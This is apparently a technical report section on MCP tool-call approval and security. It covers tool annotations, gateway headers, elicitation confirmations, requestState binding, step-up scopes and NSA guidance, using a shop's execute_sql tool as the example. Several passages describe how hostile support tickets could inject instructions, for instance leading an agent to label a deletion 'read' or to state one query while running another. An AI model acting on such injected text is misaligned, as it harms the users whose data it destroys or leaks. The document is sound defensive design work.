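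Consent during the task can be more precise than a scope if it applies to individual operations. Li and colleagues' program, ConLeash, limits approvals to a boundary and lets users start a session by setting prohibitions that later approvals cannot override. It would have trouble with `execute` because it would have to work out from the JavaScript what the code will do. The request callback receives each operation separately, so it could enforce a similar boundary, such as one website's DNS records.

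Users can't change the callback in Cloudflare's own server, but they can connect the server twice under different names, as with the Filesystem server, each time with a different API token. One token would have only read permissions, and the other would also permit edits to the product the agent is working on. The host can then allow `execute` automatically on the first connection and ask the user on the second. The second connection adds roughly 1,000 tokens of context.

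With this setup, the agent should be unable to delete anything through the first connection, whichever HTTP method its program uses, because the token doesn't permit it. The developer still has to read JavaScript before approving a call on the second connection, but not for lookups through the first.

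## What the 2026 protocol can tell the user about a call

A user asked to approve a call to `execute` or `execute_sql` sees a program and must work out what it will do. Three MCP features could add to that information or act on it: tool labels, HTTP headers, and questions that a server sends during a call. The shop's `execute_sql` is a hard test for all three because the same tool name covers both a query that looks up order 1042 and one that deletes every order.

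### Four hints and their defaults

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four true-or-false hints to each tool as tool annotations.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not change anything | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
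| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with things outside a closed domain | true |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy data and reach the outside world. But many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March 2026 post from Model Context Protocol.

The shop's developer might label the SQL tool like this:

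```json
{
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The host receives these labels in the tool's definition, before the model has written a query, so they have to fit the worst query the tool accepts. A `SELECT` carries the same warning as a `DELETE`, and a host that asks for approval before every call to a tool labeled destructive will interrupt the employee for each lookup. If the developer sets `readOnlyHint` to true to avoid those interruptions, the host may run deletions without asking.

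The third hint has the same problem, because one label can't distinguish calls that are safe to repeat from calls that aren't. If a connection breaks during a call, the July 2026 rules require the client to send the call again as a new request, according to Model Context Protocol. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but repeating a query that adds a refund could pay the customer twice.

The developer should leave `openWorldHint` at true for the shop's database tool, because the database contains support tickets, which anyone can write. Model Context Protocol advises developers to set the hint to false for tools with a closed domain, and the shop's own database can look like one. With the hint set to false, a host that checked only the output of open-world tools for hostile instructions would have skipped the ticket in the Supabase demonstration.

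### Why hosts must distrust them

Servers write their own annotations and the protocol doesn't verify them, so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A false `readOnlyHint` is particularly dangerous from a remote server, which can't read the user's files by itself but receives whatever the model puts in a tool's arguments. If a host runs the server's "read-only" search tool without asking the user first, the model could send private data to the server.

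Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked when reviewing the original proposal how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including a tool's display title. The final version lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

Hosts have mostly used the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. In March, most hosts trusted a server's labels simply because the server was installed. No MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts, so an employee at the shop could be asked to approve `execute_sql` without seeing that it was labelled destructive.

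The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong, but a contract has to be true because something depends on it. They want authorization, the transport or the runtime, rather than annotations, to enforce contracts. For the shop, "this tool usually needs a prompt" is a hint, while "this agent cannot delete orders" is a contract that the database role has to enforce.

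### Labels that change from call to call

Five proposals open in March 2026 would have added annotations or something similar. One, written by GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and data sensitivity. Others would mark tools that handle secrets or return unsafe output. By late November there were six, and an interest group was reviewing them together. Its participants include Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Anthropic.

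The group's page, from Model Context Protocol, still leaves open whether MCP should have runtime annotations, which could change between calls, and whether a tool's response should have its own annotations. The group can only recommend changes, so a label that separates the shop's lookups from its deletions will not be available soon.

The host would need such a label before deciding whether to show a prompt, but it can't judge the query itself because it can't inspect the database. The client would probably have to send the query to the server twice, first to get the label and then to run it.

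Responses look easier to label, because by then the server can determine which tables the query read. It could mark a result as containing text from strangers, and the host could apply stricter rules for the rest of the session. A commenter on Willison's newsletter proposed such a rule. Once a session is "tainted", it would either block any action that could send data out or require explicit approval for it.

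That rule works well with narrow tools. After `list_tickets` has returned customers' messages, the host could still allow `get_order` and ask only before the agent sends an email. But `execute_sql` reads both the tickets and the tokens and can write to a table that the attacker sees, so the host would have to ask about every later query, including the harmless ones.

The shop doesn't have to wait for the group, because a tool definition can already hold private fields under `_meta`. But an ordinary host won't recognise a field the shop invented, so this helps only a company that programs its own host.

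### What a gateway can read

A company may put a gateway between its employees' agents and its MCP servers to forward or block requests. Until July 2026, the gateway had to open the body of a request to find out which tool it called. Every tool call over HTTP must now repeat the tool's name in an `Mcp-Name` header, so the gateway can authorise the call without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

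A server can also have the client copy chosen arguments into headers, by marking them with `x-mcp-header` in the tool's schema. The specification's `execute_sql` sample copies the region and leaves the query in the body. If the shop used that tool to delete its cancelled orders, the parts of the call would appear in these headers:

| Part of the call | Value | Header |
|---|---|---|
| tool name | `execute_sql` | `Mcp-Name` |
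| region | `us-west1` | `Mcp-Param-Region` |
| query | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'` | none |

A lookup in the same region would have identical headers, so the gateway can't use them to block deletions while allowing lookups. It can still use them to send the call to the right data centre, limit how often an agent uses the tool, or refuse `execute_sql` to employees who only need `get_order`.

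*HTTP Standardization*, the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the headers, was mainly about routing, so this isn't an oversight. Without the region header, a load balancer has to decrypt the request and parse its body before it can choose between a cluster in Oregon and one in Belgium.

A developer could also mark the query for copying into a header, because the rules allow any string. That would be a poor choice for SQL because headers are exposed to every proxy and log along the way, and a query may contain a customer's email address. The client also has to encode any query that runs over several lines, and some web servers reject headers longer than about 8 kilobytes. Even if the gateway could see the whole query, it would be making the same kind of text check that failed in nearly all of Hildebrand's SQL servers.

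A `mode` argument, set to "read" or "write" and copied into a header, is unreliable on its own because the model fills it in, and a hostile ticket could lead the model to mark a deletion as "read". *HTTP Standardization* warns that a model may influence header values and forbids treating them as trusted in security decisions. The value becomes reliable only if the server uses a read-only database account whenever the mode is "read". A developer who sets that up may as well offer two tools, as Google does, because both the gateway and the host can then tell reads from writes by the tool's name.

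Header checks also depend on the server. A dishonest client could put `get_order` in the header and `execute_sql` in the body, so the server must compare the two and reject a mismatch. Servers on older versions of the protocol don't do this, so Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* advises gateways that enforce a policy to reject requests whose protocol version doesn't require the comparison.

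Within those limits, a gateway is a useful place for a company to block a tool, since the block applies even if an employee has turned prompts off. The gateway can't block calls to a local server that communicates through standard input and output, because those calls have no HTTP headers.

### A deletion that waits for an answer

A server can ask the user a question during a call, which MCP calls elicitation. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains that before July, the original call stayed open while the client answered. The server now ends the call with a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

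Suppose the employee asks the agent to clear out cancelled orders, and the model calls `execute_sql` with the deletion shown above. The server recognises a deletion, counts the matching orders and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
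          "mode": "form",
          "message": "This query will permanently delete 212 orders.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": {
                "type": "boolean",
                "title": "Delete 212 orders",
                "default": false
              }
            },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
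        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-state-from-server"
  }
}
```

Nothing has changed in the database yet. The host shows the message as a form, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires it to make clear which server is asking and to offer ways to decline and cancel. If the employee ticks the box and submits the form, the client sends the call again:

```json
{
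  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirm": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-state-from-server"
  }
}
```

The server checks the answer, runs the query and returns an ordinary result. If the employee declines or closes the form, the server should not change the orders.

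The main gain is that the message includes the number of orders the query would delete. A host can show the query but can't count those orders. An employee who can't read SQL can still see that 212 is far more than the dozen they expected.

The employee can also set `execute_sql` to "allow" in the host, run lookups without interruption and still get a question about deletions. No host setting for the tool could distinguish lookups from deletions on its own. Because the question appears only for risky calls, people are less likely to click through it without reading.

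A question from the server can also make up for a poor approval prompt in the host. In the summer of 2026, a bug in Cursor left the arguments of MCP calls out of its approval prompt, so users of Supabase's `execute_sql` saw the SQL only after it had run. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review* suggested having the agent state the exact SQL in the chat first. That works if the agent runs the query it states, but an agent following malicious instructions in a ticket could state one query and run another.

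### Supabase's plans

When the new specification came out, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said the company had wanted elicitation for some time. Its server keeps no connection open between calls, which had made the old method difficult. Parameshwaran named two uses for it, confirming the cost of a new project and "a query that would delete data".

Supabase's README for the server in late July mentioned neither use, and creating a project still required a separate tool called `confirm_cost`.

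Elicitation could improve on that older method. According to the release notes for version 0.3.0 of Supabase's server, the model first looked up the price, then called `confirm_cost`, and passed the resulting confirmation number to the tool that created the project. The user confirmed the cost by accepting the host's prompt for `confirm_cost`. If the user had already allowed that tool by name, the model could confirm costs on its own.

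Another server, whose code is reproduced in Glama's *confirm_destructive_operation*, makes the confirmation a true-or-false argument called `user_confirmation`, which the model fills in. According to the tool's description, the model should review the risks with the user first, but it can skip this step and still pass "true".

With elicitation, the client sends the answer in a separate field, but the server still can't verify that a person gave it. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes how MCP's official Ruby client passes each question to a handler written by the host's developer and then repeats the call automatically. The developer could write a handler that accepts everything.

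For high-stakes calls, a server can use URL mode, in which the host opens a web page that the server controls. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server gets the actual decision from the page, much as the shop did with its approval page for the orders API. The server has to check that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent made the call.

### What the server has to get right

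The question appears only if the server detects that a query needs one. A search for the word `DELETE` would miss a `SELECT` that calls the shop's refund function. The developer can instead have the server run each query in a read-only transaction first. If Postgres rejects the query because it would change data, as it would with the refund call, the server asks the employee before running it with write access.

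Neither method stops the agent from reading the tokens, so the shop still needs a role that can't read the token table.

The host also has to support elicitation. Clients declare it on every request, and a server must not send a question to one that hasn't. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* gives the position in August 2026, based on each product's documentation, changelog or code:

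| Host | Form | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Codex | yes | yes |
| Claude Code | yes | documented, but a user reports that it fails |
| Cursor | yes | not documented |
| Copilot CLI | yes | not documented |
| Claude.ai | no | no |
| Gemini CLI | no | no |

Support is common among the major coding agents but much rarer among the open-source hosts and kits that Yao and colleagues found to have no approval step of their own.

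If a host can't ask the user to confirm a deletion, the server can refuse the deletion or run it unconfirmed. When it refuses, it can return a protocol error that identifies the missing capability. Refusal is the right default for the shop, because a confirmation that some hosts skip doesn't limit what the agent can do, but employees on those hosts would have to delete orders some other way.

### Tying the answer to the query

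The repeated call is a separate request that contains the query again, so a poorly written server might ask the user to approve one query and then run whatever query arrives with "accept". The `requestState` field exists partly to prevent this. The server puts any state it needs for the repeated call into this string, and the client must return it unchanged.

For the deletion, the string could contain the following, protected by a code that only the server's secret key can produce:

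```json
{
  "user": "employee-17",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T14:05:00Z",
  "request": "tools/call",
  "digest": "hash of the tool name and the query",
  "rows": 212
}
```

When the call comes back, the server recomputes the hash. If the model or an attacker has changed the query, the hashes differ and the server rejects the call. GitLab's Duo uses the same technique to remember exact commands, but the approval described here expires within minutes.

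Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires (MUST) servers to protect the state against tampering if it affects authorization or what the server does. It only recommends (SHOULD) that the state identify the user and the original request and include an expiry time. A server could therefore comply with every MUST and still accept a confirmation given for a different query.

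Even if the developer follows all of this advice, an approved call can run twice before it expires, for example because the connection broke and the client sent it again. The specification leaves it to the server to prevent this, so the shop would have to keep a record of the confirmations it has used, which is essential for refunds.

The same query can also affect different orders a minute later. If a colleague cancels another order while the employee is reading the form, the query deletes 213 orders. The example therefore stores the number of rows, so that the server can run the deletion in a transaction and undo it if the count has changed. For a stricter check, the server can store a hash of the order numbers and compare that instead.

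### Permissions that grow during a task

A server can also limit a call through the access token. Its list of tools must not depend on the connection, but it may depend on the token's scopes. The shop could show `refund_order` only to employees whose token includes a refund scope, much as GitHub's server does with classic tokens. This filtering applies to whole tools, so the server can only show or hide `execute_sql`.

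Requests for further scopes can be finer, because the server may decide which scopes a call needs from its arguments. If an employee's token permits only reading, the server could answer the deletion like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="orders:write",
                         resource_metadata="https://shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
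                         error_description="Deleting orders requires write access"
```

The client then takes the employee through authorization again and repeats the call with a new token. Unlike a question during the call, this step-up authorization gives the employee no details of the particular deletion, and the permission lasts after the deletion is done. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells clients to request the new scopes together with all those they requested before, so that other operations keep working. After one approved deletion, the agent can delete more orders with the same token, so the arrangement is again close to per-tool consent.

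The protection a scope gives also depends on the server classifying the query correctly, unless each scope has its own database account. If the server always connects as the `support_reader` role for tokens without `orders:write`, Postgres will reject a deletion that the server fails to detect.

Support for argument-dependent scopes is limited. In March 2026, *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed code for one of MCP's official software development kits that would check scopes before a tool runs. Developers would declare the scopes for each tool, so `execute_sql` would need the write scope even for a lookup. A Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the editor offered no way to grant a missing scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and start again.

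### What the NSA asked for

The US National Security Agency published its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), in May 2026, two months before the new specification. The guidance cites the November 2025 version, so some of its criticism concerns rules that have since changed.

The agency complains that some implementations can't record approvals at all. Where approval exists, a server the user already trusts can often change what it does without new approval. The July release doesn't solve this. A server may change its list of tools at any time, and a host that stores approval by tool name may apply it to a tool that now does more. Hosts could compare the new definition with the one the user approved, but this would miss a change in the database account that `execute_sql` uses, because the account isn't in the definition.

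The NSA also criticised MCP for having no way to exchange role-based permissions at the start of a connection. Tool lists that depend on scopes partly address this. The NSA recommends cryptographically binding sensitive messages in general to their time and context. The specification's rules for `requestState` are similar, but they apply only to calls that a server has interrupted.

Two of its recommendations apply directly to generic tools. The first is to validate every argument against a well-defined schema and expected ranges. This is good advice for `get_order`, but a schema for `execute_sql` can require little more than that the query be a string. The second is that a tool which runs a shell command, queries a database or calls an outside service should do so "within strict resource and permission boundaries". For the shop, this means a restricted database role, which works whichever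 version of the protocol the host supports.

The agency also wants organisations to log every tool call with its exact parameters. A gateway that logs only the new headers would record that an employee's agent called `execute_sql` in `us-west1`, but nothing about the 212 orders. The shop has to log the query in the server or the database.
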